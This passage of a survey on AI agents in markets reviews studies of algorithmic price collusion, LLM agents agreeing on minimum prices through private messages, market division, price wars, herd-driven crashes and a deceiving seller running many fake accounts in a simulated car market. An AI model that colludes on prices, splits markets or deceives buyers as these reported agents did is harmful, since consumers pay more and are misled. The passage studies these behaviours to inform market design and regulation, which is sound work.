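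Software that checks rivals' prices constantly makes these conditions easier to meet. If sellers reprice daily and discount profits by 10% a year, δ is about 0.9997, which is high enough in theory to sustain collusion among thousands of sellers. But pricing at cost in every round is also an equilibrium, and the formula doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach.

### The Q-learning experiments of 2020

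*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would find the collusive equilibrium by themselves. The programs were Q-learners, the trial-and-error algorithms from the auction experiments described earlier, but with a memory of the last round's prices. Each of two programs chose among 15 prices. With 225 possible pairs of past prices, each program had 3,375 payoff estimates to learn. The programs chose at random at first and experimented less over time. They had a discount factor of 0.95, could not communicate and knew nothing about the market.

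The two products were slightly different, so even competing sellers could charge more than cost. With a cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

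Under the demand formula, moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would raise the share of customers who buy nothing from about 6% to 27%. It would also reduce consumers' gains by about 54% and total welfare by about 14%. The programs usually set prices somewhat below the monopoly price.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may simply have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, and both then raised their prices back to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the original cut. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, reducing the discounted profits of the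 program that made it by 3% to 4% on average.

This punishment is milder than a grim trigger, which the programs never learned. A program that experiments will sooner or later undercut its rival by accident, and a grim trigger would then trap them both in a permanent price war. Two other tests support the idea that the punishments held prices up. Programs without memory, which can't punish anyone, made only small extra profits. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 cut the profit gain from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12% could have come from rounding in the list of allowed prices.

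### Do learners need special conditions to collude?

In a typical experiment, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change per minute, that would take more than a year and a half, with costly mistakes along the way. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, but note that prices start to rise much earlier.

The result depended less on other details of the market. The profit gain was 85% in the main example, which had two sellers, and fell to 64% with three and 56% with four. In the two-seller case, halving one seller's costs lowered the gain only to 76%, and large random swings in demand lowered it to 70%. But all the sellers in these tests used the same kind of algorithm, and real firms might not.

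Learning algorithms can also arrive at high prices without any threats. *Naive algorithmic collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) studied bandit algorithms, which learn the average payoff of each action and have no information about rivals. Some of them still learned to collude consistently. For example, suppose two identical programs sell the item from the first example, start in the same state and never choose at random. They always pick the same price, so each observes a profit of 6 at a price of 8 and a profit of 0 at a price of 4, but never observes the profit from charging less than the other. This kind of collusion is fragile, because a rival that undercuts the programs will take their customers without triggering deliberate retaliation.

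In *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality*, Cartea, Chang and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about whether limited learners can reach collusive equilibria in principle. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any division of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The classic versions prove that equilibria with these payoffs exist, but not that players would find them.

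Cartea and colleagues consider learners that remember a limited number of past rounds and sometimes make mistakes. The learners must play a potential game, like that of the two self-driving cars, and see everyone's past actions. Price competition between two products qualifies when demand for each is linear in both prices and each product's price has the same effect on demand for the other. Learners with enough memory and patience that make few enough mistakes have some chance of learning strategies that come close to any chosen payoffs of this kind. These strategies also form an approximate equilibrium, even after someone deviates.

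The paper concludes that competition authorities are right to worry. But its theorem guarantees only that the probability is above zero, and it covers competitive payoffs as well as collusive ones. The theorem therefore shows that limited learners can collude, but not how often they will. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis beyond potential games to general repeated games, with learning rules that include Q-learning.

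### Language models as price-setters

Language models avoid the problem of slow training because they start with some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested GPT-4 in the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

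The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability wording led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

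The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds for three later comparisons, with profits on a scale 100 times that of the original market.

| Market | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, wording that mentions lower prices | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same wording but told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, wording about profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
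| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits left prices almost unchanged, although in theory agents that put less weight on future profits should find it harder to collude. The instruction also made price wars 1.7 times as likely to come up in the agents' notes. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future led the model to reason about it more.

They also tested whether the agents' written worries affected their prices. They rewound the simulations to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of price wars explains only part of the result.

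A careful seller could easily miss the risk of collusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. Every seller in a market could get the same assurance and give its agent innocent instructions, and prices could still end up collusive.

### Dividing the market

Sellers of several goods can avoid competition by each taking a different one. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two agents running on the same model produced two goods for 50 rounds, without communicating or knowing each other's payoffs. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50.

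In one run with GPT-4.1, each agent ended up as the only seller of the good it made more cheaply. Neither returned to the market it had left, although returning would have been profitable in the short run. Consumers' gains were 27% lower than in the competitive equilibrium. Many of the six models tested divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

The study's demand and cost figures imply that total welfare in the GPT-4.1 run fell by less than 1%, because almost everything consumers lost went to the firms or was offset by cheaper production from specialisation. If both firms had a cost of 50, dividing the market completely at monopoly prices would lower total welfare by about 16%. Lin and colleagues found that agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, where specialisation saves almost nothing.

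Collusion can arise between sellers and platforms as well as among sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. Their strategies reinforce each other and harm consumers without any agreement between the two sides.

### Agents that can talk to each other

Private messages make it much easier to settle on a price. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. The agents could message one another or stay silent, and their instructions gave no purpose for the messages. Sellers proposed minimum prices, told one another not to undercut, and took turns winning the best trades. Another model, o3, read each game's records and scored the evidence of illegal conduct from 0 to 10. The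 table shows the highest-scoring model from each developer.

| Model | Games with a score of 7 or more |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% |
| o4-mini | 62% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 57% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36% |

Grok 3 Beta had the lowest score overall, at 19%. These figures are only a rough guide to how the models would behave in a real market. They depend on one model's judgment of what counts as illegal, and the agents were told that they were purely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks. The trading rules also made coordination unusually rewarding, because each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

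The same behaviour appears in more recent models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. Each had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent warned the others in the first round that a price war would burn everyone's margin, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

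When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices is weaker evidence of collusion than agreeing on a minimum, because competing sellers of an identical product also end up at the same price. The markup over the wholesale cost distinguishes collusion from competition.

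### What makes collusion break down

Most of these experiments used copies of one model with similar instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers instead. Its main agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the demand formula. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

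| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
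| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The discount-factor condition explains why collusion is weaker between patient and short-sighted agents. The short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting than it expects to lose in a price war, so its patient rival can't rely on it to keep prices high. Data matters because a seller has to see a price cut to punish it. Language models and Q-learners also seem unable to interpret each other's price changes. A language model may raise its price to signal that its rival should do the same, but a Q-learner processes the increase only as new price and profit data.

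The effect of the number of sellers is harder to explain by patience alone. Five sellers need a discount factor of only 0.8, and three sellers reached higher prices than two. Five agents may have trouble settling on the same high price in the first place, as agreement took longer with each extra seller. Anthropic's games suggest that private messages can solve this problem even for larger groups, although its agents also ran on different models from the ones Keppo and colleagues used.

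Differences between sellers don't always help customers. When a model with 32 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) faced one with 14 billion, the larger model led by setting a high price and the smaller one followed. They took longer to settle than two equal models but ended up at almost the same price. Fish and colleagues likewise found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers had different instructions. The seller whose instructions mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more. Varied agents therefore make a market safer mainly when they differ in patience, information or the ability to interpret rivals' moves.

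### Traders who hold back information

In a securities market, collusion can make prices less accurate. Suppose a share is worth 60 and trades at 50. Two speculators know its true value. Each share they buy raises the price by 0.10, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 33 shares, the price rises to 56.67 and each makes about 111. If they collude and buy only 25 shares each, each makes 125, but the price reaches only 55, which leaves it 5 below the true value instead of 3.33.

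Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a more complex version of this market. Q-learners with private information traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the share's value, and other investors, who responded only to its price. A market maker set the price. The learners could not communicate, yet they made more than competitive profits in a wide range of conditions, and they did so in two ways.

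When there is little random trading and the price-driven investors don't keep prices close to the true value, the learning speculators use threats. They can't see one another's orders, but an unexpectedly large price move suggests somebody has traded too aggressively. They respond by trading aggressively themselves, which lowers everyone's profits. This works only if cheating shows up in prices and the speculators' own orders move prices little enough to leave profits worth protecting.

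Where threats can't sustain collusion, a flaw in learning has the same effect. Trading aggressively on information makes profits more variable, because random orders from other people can make any single trade turn out well or badly. A learner that has bad luck with an aggressive strategy stops using it and never corrects its low estimate of the strategy's profits, while a learner that has good luck keeps using it until the luck averages out. Only the pessimistic mistakes last, so the learners drift towards cautious trading. Dou and colleagues call this route to collusion "artificial stupidity" and the route through threats "artificial intelligence".

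Collusion through threats mainly takes money from the price-driven investors, while collusion through the learning flaw mainly takes it from noise traders. Less random trading strengthens the first kind and weakens the second. Both kinds reduced liquidity, made prices less informative and increased mispricing.

The speculators all used the same simple algorithm with the same settings, so the simulation shows what can happen and is not a forecast. Dou and colleagues argue that real traders may also converge on similar algorithms, because rivals would copy any improvement until nobody made much profit. This argument seems less convincing if a firm can keep its improvement secret long enough to profit from it.

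Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the Wharton researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but the loss of accuracy is the same either way. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reports that later work by the Wharton researchers shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices have risen.

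### Petrol stations and rented flats

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose what software they use or how it works. According to Keppo and colleagues, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station should have benefited even when its rivals didn't use it. The result also fits Keppo and colleagues' finding that a language model and a Q-learner struggle to collude. But the study can't show what the programs had learned, or whether they punished price cuts as the simulated programs did.

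*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) summarises a study by Calder-Wang and Kim of apartment buildings between 2005 and 2019. Buildings that adopted pricing software charged higher rents than others and adjusted them more closely to market conditions. This closer adjustment makes the higher rents ambiguous evidence of collusion, because some landlords may previously have charged less than the market would bear, and better information alone could have led them to raise rents.

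When many landlords use the same rental software supplier, it can also coordinate them by combining their private data and recommending rents to all of them. The pricing experiments above leave this out. The US Justice Department targeted this sharing of information in its case against RealPage, one such supplier. Keppo and colleagues offer some experimental support for concern about such sharing, since unequal access to data cut the price increase in their market from 22% to 7%.

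## Why can individually sensible agents destabilise a market?

Collusion benefits the sellers, but agents can also destabilise a market in ways that leave almost everyone worse off, even when each behaves sensibly given what it knows. One cause is feedback, where agents respond to a price change in ways that push the price further in the same direction. The other is monoculture, where agents built on the same model or data all make the same mistake at once.

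### How selling leads to more selling

Suppose many investors tell their agents to sell some shares whenever prices fall. This is a reasonable way for each investor to limit losses. But when bad news lowers prices by 2%, the agents' sales lower them by another 1%. The agents then sell again, which lowers prices by another 0.5%, and so on, with each fall half the size of the previous one. The total fall is 4%, twice what the news alone would have caused.

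Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a general formula. If every fall of 1% triggers sales that lower prices by a further κ%, an initial fall of Δ grows to

Δ / (1 − κ)

κ is proportional to the share of the market that follows the rule. If κ is 0.4, a 2% fall grows to about 3.3%. If twice as many investors adopt the rule, κ rises to 0.8 and the same news lowers prices by 10%. Once κ reaches 1, the formula puts no limit on the fall. This assumes that sales move prices in proportion to their size. In real markets, doubling a sale usually less than doubles its effect, which slows down large spirals.

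### Why agents join a trend instead of opposing it

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) shows that profit-seeking agents may worsen a price spiral by selling when others sell, instead of stopping it by buying. In this model, a formula sets the price, and a group of herd-followers buys after every rise and sells after every fall. Other agents can trade with the herd, trade against it or stay out.

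Trading against the herd always loses money on average, because nothing in the model pulls the price back to an underlying value. Trading with the herd becomes more profitable as more agents do it, since their orders prolong the trend. In one example, it earns 0.185 per trade if no other profit-seeker joins in, which doesn't cover the fee of 0.2. If half of them join, it earns 0.211, which is enough to cover the fee.

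Whether learning agents end up following the herd depends on how many follow it at first. When 15% did, the share fell to 0.9%, but when 40% did, it rose to 98%. If all of them follow, the average run of falling prices lasts 3.59 periods instead of 2.62. This result could change if the same asset also trades on another exchange, because agents can then profit by buying where it is cheap and selling where it is expensive, which pulls the two prices together.

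Market makers can also steady the price, because they earn a spread for taking the other side of the herd's trades. In the same example, they shorten the average run of falling prices to 2.00 periods when no profit-seekers follow the herd. But they lose money on long trends, so they all leave once the capital following the herd passes 0.51 and return only when it drops below 0.21.

A regulator who monitors only volatility could miss this instability. Aldridge compares a market where agents follow the last price change with one where the same number trade against it. When the agents move the price as much as typical news does, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. Yet volatility, trading volume and the frequency of large losses are identical in the two markets.

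The two markets differ in how often a price change follows the direction of the last one. By the paper's formula, a regulator could tell them apart with 95% reliability from 27 price changes. If the agents' effect is a tenth as large as that of news, the regulator would need about 2,700.

### Speculators that start the trend

Agents that plan ahead can create a trend in order to exploit it. The learning speculators in the Wharton study of collusion reacted only to past results. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the speculators could also anticipate how the market would develop and traded alongside trend-followers.

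Suppose a share's true value rises from 50 to 60. The speculators keep buying until the price reaches 70, and the rise attracts trend-followers. The speculators then sell to them, and the price drops back to 60. Trend-followers who bought near the top lose money.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why speculators should find it hard to coordinate on creating a bubble. Once the bubble is large, each of them would gain by selling before the others. And if one of them stops the bubble from forming, the others have little profit to withhold as punishment. The simulated agents still learned to coordinate without communicating, by making their trades depend on price movements. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and profited from them.

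Goldstein argues that such experiments predict real behaviour better than laboratory experiments on people do, because the algorithms have no information about whether a market is real. But the other traders are also simulated. Real trend-followers might change their strategy after repeated losses, which would leave the speculators with nobody to exploit.

### Errors that don't average out

Monoculture can do damage even if agents never react to one another. Suppose n agents each estimate what something is worth. Their errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

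(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as more agents join, but the first does not, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The table sets σ² to 1.

| Agents | Variance if errors are independent | Variance if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3007 |

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a thousand agents' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent ones. If a thousand shopping agents typically misjudge the value of a lamp by 2, their average will typically be off by about 0.06 if their errors are independent, but by about 1.1 if the correlation is 0.3. Correlated errors also limit what good market rules can do. Aldridge points out that rules that work well with random traders may fail when traders' errors are correlated.

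A shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kohli cites a 2021 proof of this by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. Suppose two firms each hire one person from a long list of applicants, only one of whom is good. The two firms are equally likely to choose first. Each firm's own interviewer has a 50% chance of spotting the good applicant, while an algorithm available to both has a 70% chance.

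If both firms use their own interviewers, there is a 75% chance that one of them hires the good applicant. If both use the algorithm, the chance is only 70%, because an applicant it misses for one firm is missed by both. Even so, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 35% chance of hiring the good applicant if it does the same, and a 32.5% chance if it uses its own interviewer.

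When Anthropic asked similar agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity, they got in one another's way. An agent that asks for a slot more often is more likely to get one, unless the others do the same. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that asked 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on the same software project independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models. It suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, though whether this works depends on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is.

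### A price war that bankrupts the sellers

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, tested language models in two simulated markets. In the first, called The Crash, five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each firm starts with 500 in cash and pays 1 for every unit it stocks, plus 2 a day in overhead. Customers compare a few firms chosen at random and buy from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market for good.

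The table shows what happened when each customer compared three firms.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

As in Bertrand competition, each firm had a reason to undercut the others, but the Gemini firms kept cutting prices until they were selling below cost. After most of them had gone bankrupt, the survivor raised its price to more than three times the cost, so customers gained only while the price war lasted.

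Pricing agents in other experiments did the opposite and colluded. The number of sellers may be one reason for the difference, since Keppo and colleagues found that collusion almost disappeared with five sellers. Memory may be another, since these firms saw only their last three days of results, whereas the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments saw up to 100 rounds.

Karten and colleagues then introduced "stabilising firms", which had instructions to keep their price above cost even if rivals went lower. The results depended heavily on how many firms each customer compared:

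- **One firm.** With three stabilising firms out of five, only 13% to 20% of firms went bankrupt.
- **Three firms.** With three stabilising firms, more than 80% of Gemini and GPT firms still went bankrupt, which for GPT was worse than with none. With five, the figure for Gemini fell to 7%.
- **Five firms.** More than 65% went bankrupt under every model, even when all five were stabilising firms.

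The simulation's rules probably explain part of the last result. If every customer compares all five prices, the cheapest firm makes every sale that day, even if no firm sells below cost. The others still pay their overhead and a daily tax of 5% on their cash. A firm that sold nothing would go bankrupt in about 51 days.

### One deceiver with many identities

The second market builds on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", a lemon being a bad used car. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are bad. A good car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 3 to its owner and 4 to a buyer. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most 7, the average value to a buyer. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to 4 or less. The market loses the gain of 2 that each sale of a good car would have created.

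Reputations can solve this problem if sellers have to keep their names. In *Agent Bazaar*, twelve sellers offer cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, but one deceiver runs several seller accounts. All of its cars are poor, but it advertises them as better, using a different writing style for each account. Buyers rate their sellers after each purchase. When an account's approval drops below 30%, the deceiver closes it and opens a new one with a starting score of 80%. Computer scientists call this use of false identities a Sybil attack.

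When the deceiver ran three of the twelve accounts, it took less than 5% of the market's revenue, whichever model the buyers ran on. When it ran nine, it took between 10% and 17%. Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash resisted better than those running on GPT 5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but they also bought less. Bids fell from about ten a round when the deceiver ran three accounts to six when it ran nine. Some of this drop must come from having fewer honest sellers, so lost trust can't explain all of it.

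Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations while those of the deceiver's accounts fell to 40–50%, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues therefore added "sceptical guardians", buyers instructed to check each price against the usual range for the claimed quality and to compare the description with the seller's reputation. With six false accounts and Gemini buyers, this cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers went from large losses to roughly breaking even.

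### Training a model to keep markets stable

Because instructions were not enough in the harder markets, Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small open model (Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters). It trained against copies of the untrained model, in markets that became harder as it improved. In The Crash, its stability score rose from 0.39 to 0.64. In the car market, it detected 92% of the deceiver's listings, up from 88%, but it was cautious about honest ones too, buying only 17% to 33% of the time.

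The paper reports that firms without stabilising instructions also benefited, with their survival rate rising from 0% to 68% during training. The 0% figure is hard to interpret because training began with markets made up of five stabilising firms.

They compared 20 models on an Economic Alignment Score, the average of four parts.

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Stability | Few bankruptcies and steady prices |
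| Integrity | Detecting the deceiver and not buying from it |
| Welfare | The share of the market that survives |
| Profitability | The agents' profits |

The trained model scored highest, at 0.79. Hermes 3, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60, the untrained Qwen model 0.47 and GPT 5.4 0.38. Larger models did not reliably score higher, since Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and Hermes 4, which also has 405 billion parameters, scored 0.18. The trained model was the only one trained in the markets that the score covers, so its lead may not carry over to other markets.

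The score is also a questionable measure of a shared objective because its welfare part counts surviving firms and leaves out what customers pay. During training, the price in The Crash settled near 2, twice the cost of a unit. Five firms that all refuse to follow a price cut could get a high score while charging customers as much as a cartel would.

### Do shared models or shared rules cause crashes?

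Kohli built a more realistic model, using actual returns on 20 large US shares from 1990 to 2022 and data on which chatbots people use. In the model, AI agents manage clients' portfolios, but they follow programmed rules and are not language models. Half of the agents sell when volatility rises, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves.

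The variance formula suggests that shared models should be a serious problem. One provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026, and at that concentration the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over many providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors only to about 3.5, because different companies' models also tend to agree.

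Yet having fewer providers did not increase market-wide selling. Shared views mostly led agents to sell one share and buy another, which can distort the prices of individual shares without lowering the whole market. Concentration mattered more when a single provider's model went wrong. When one provider was fed false bad news, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider had 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers.

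The risk rules caused market-wide selling by making many agents sell at the same time. Kohli found that when agents managed 5% of the market, they caused a five-day fall of more than 1.41% only 1% of the time. When they managed 15%, that threshold rose to 2.16%. These thresholds were roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older type of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

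If each sale is spread over several days, agents that respond to volatility will sell less, but this should not help with agents that respond to losses. Suppose a sale lowers the price by 5%. Volatility depends on squared price changes, so selling in one day adds 25 to the sum of squares, while five daily falls of 1% add only 5. The price ends up 5% lower either way, so the losses are the same.

The full model gave nearly the opposite result. The table shows how the five-day fall changed when every agent followed the same type of rule.

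| Agents' rule | Sales spread over five days | Different settings for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sell when volatility rises | −19% | −65% |
| Sell after a set loss | −34% | −8%, not statistically significant |

Most volatility came from news that affected everyone, so slower selling couldn't remove its source. It did help with loss rules, because each sale's effect on the price fades over time, so several small sales push the price down less than one large one. Combining both remedies with a limit on the agents' daily trading cut the fall by 63% in the original mix of agents, at no measurable cost to clients.

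Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 crisis, they made the low point 1.5 points shallower, because they had sold early and started buying back before prices reached the bottom. The model leaves out investors who deliberately trade against the agents, who would make the falls smaller, and investors who trade ahead of them, who could make the falls larger.

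### Evidence from real markets

Spirals have happened in real markets with much simpler programs. In October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of US shares under "portfolio insurance", a strategy that used formulas to sell shares as prices fell. The market lost more than a fifth of its value in a day, and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. In August 2007, funds that traded by mathematical models and held similar positions all sold at once. Karten and colleagues compare their price war to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

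There is much less data on learning agents. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three types of trader on nearly two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. Herd-followers earned a bonus for following recent price trends, "manipulators" earned one for trading often, and "rational" traders earned one for good returns at low risk. Herd-followers had the most frequent periods of heavy losses, though these were short, while manipulators had the fewest but longest.

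The agents traded at real market prices, but their trades could not affect those prices and they did not interact with one another. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of them would destabilise a market. A herd-follower's losses don't last long because it sells half of its maximum holding after each fall, so it is out of the market after two falls. If its trades moved prices, those sales could prolong the fall for everyone else. The results are also preliminary. The paper gives the number of training runs per configuration as five in one place and one in another, and some of the rational traders learned to stop trading.

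The prices showed no significant sign of trend-following from one hour to the next. Hours with losses above 2% clustered slightly, in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours instead of the 1.02 to 1.04 expected by chance. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to volatility, which tends to stay high after it rises. Feedback could still occur over shorter intervals, or only during crises, in which case a two-year average would hide it.

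## Which market rules steer AI agents towards a chosen objective?

In Kohli's model, crashes became smaller when agents spread out their sales. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, Q-learners stopped bidding low when the winner paid the second-highest bid. Neither change altered what the agents wanted. A designer who hopes to steer agents through rules alone has to predict how they will respond, and Chen and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels:

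maximise J(θ, π\*(θ)) over θ, subject to U<sub>h</sub>(θ, π\*(θ)) ≥ L<sub>h</sub> for every person h

Here θ is the set of rules, J is the designer's measure of a good outcome, and π\*(θ) is how people and agents behave once they have adapted to the rules. U<sub>h</sub> is how well person h does, and L<sub>h</sub> is a floor on U<sub>h</sub>, such as what that person gets in the existing market.

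A traffic example in *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) shows why the response matters. Four drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow road that takes 10 minutes for every driver on it and a wide road that always takes 45. The drivers split evenly, so each needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a shortcut that joins the two narrow roads and takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it needs only 20 + 30 = 50 minutes. But the shortcut is quicker for each driver whatever the others do, so all four take it and each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A designer might open the shortcut after assuming that most drivers would keep their old routes, but would leave it closed after working out π\*.

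For an agent that learns by trading, the market's payments are its reward, so changing the rules changes what it learns to do, even if its code stays the same. If an exchange pays whoever reacts first to news, agents learn to react quickly. A language model that doesn't learn from its trades won't adapt this way, but it may read about the new rules in its instructions, and principals are likely to stop using agents that earn little under them.

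### Taxing the harm an agent causes

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the harm it does to others. In the earlier example, a trade gave the buyer and seller a combined gain of 6 but harmed a neighbour by 8. With a tax of 8, no price would leave both traders better off, so their agents would not trade. If the combined gain were 12, they would trade and pay the tax, and total welfare would rise by 4. The agents don't need to know anything about the neighbour. VCG payments and difference rewards apply the same idea to the effects that agents have on one another.

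The designer has to estimate the harm to set the tax, and a tax of 5 would have been too low to stop the first trade. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. In the example of the two self-driving cars, any flat motorway toll between 1 and 6 produces the best outcome, in which one car takes the beach road.

A learning program can also set the taxes. In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, simulated workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses. A separate program learned to set income tax rates that balanced equality against productivity, while the workers learned to respond. Chen and colleagues treat the AI Economist as a precedent for their own formula.

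The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income between periods. If the rate is 40% on the first 10 of income and 10% on anything above that, a worker who earns 10 in each of two years pays 8 in total, but one who earns 20 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 5. The learned taxes still did better than the standard schedules in the comparison, though the workers were much simpler than today's agents.

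### Giving agents a share in each other's losses

D3C, the method that Gemp and colleagues propose, changes agents' rewards without a central tax authority. Agent i has its own loss, f<sub>i</sub>, such as its driving time, but it learns to minimise a mixture:

f<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ji</sub>f<sub>j</sub>

A<sub>ji</sub> is the share of agent j's loss that counts towards agent i's score. Each agent decides how to divide its own loss among the agents' scores. Its shares must add up to 1, so the scores always add up to the agents' total loss. At first, 99% of each agent's loss counts towards its own score.

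The example of the two cars shows how much mixing can be necessary. Let m be the share of each car's score that comes from the other car's payoff. If the first car is on the motorway, the second scores 3 by joining it and 2(1 − m) + 6m, or 2 + 4m, by taking the beach road. The second car therefore chooses the beach road once m exceeds a quarter.

Agents learn their shares as they go. Agent i updates its list of shares, A<sub>i</sub>, by

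A<sub>i</sub> ← A<sub>i</sub> − η∇[max(0, df<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup>/dt + ε) + νD(e<sub>i</sub>‖A<sub>i</sub>)]

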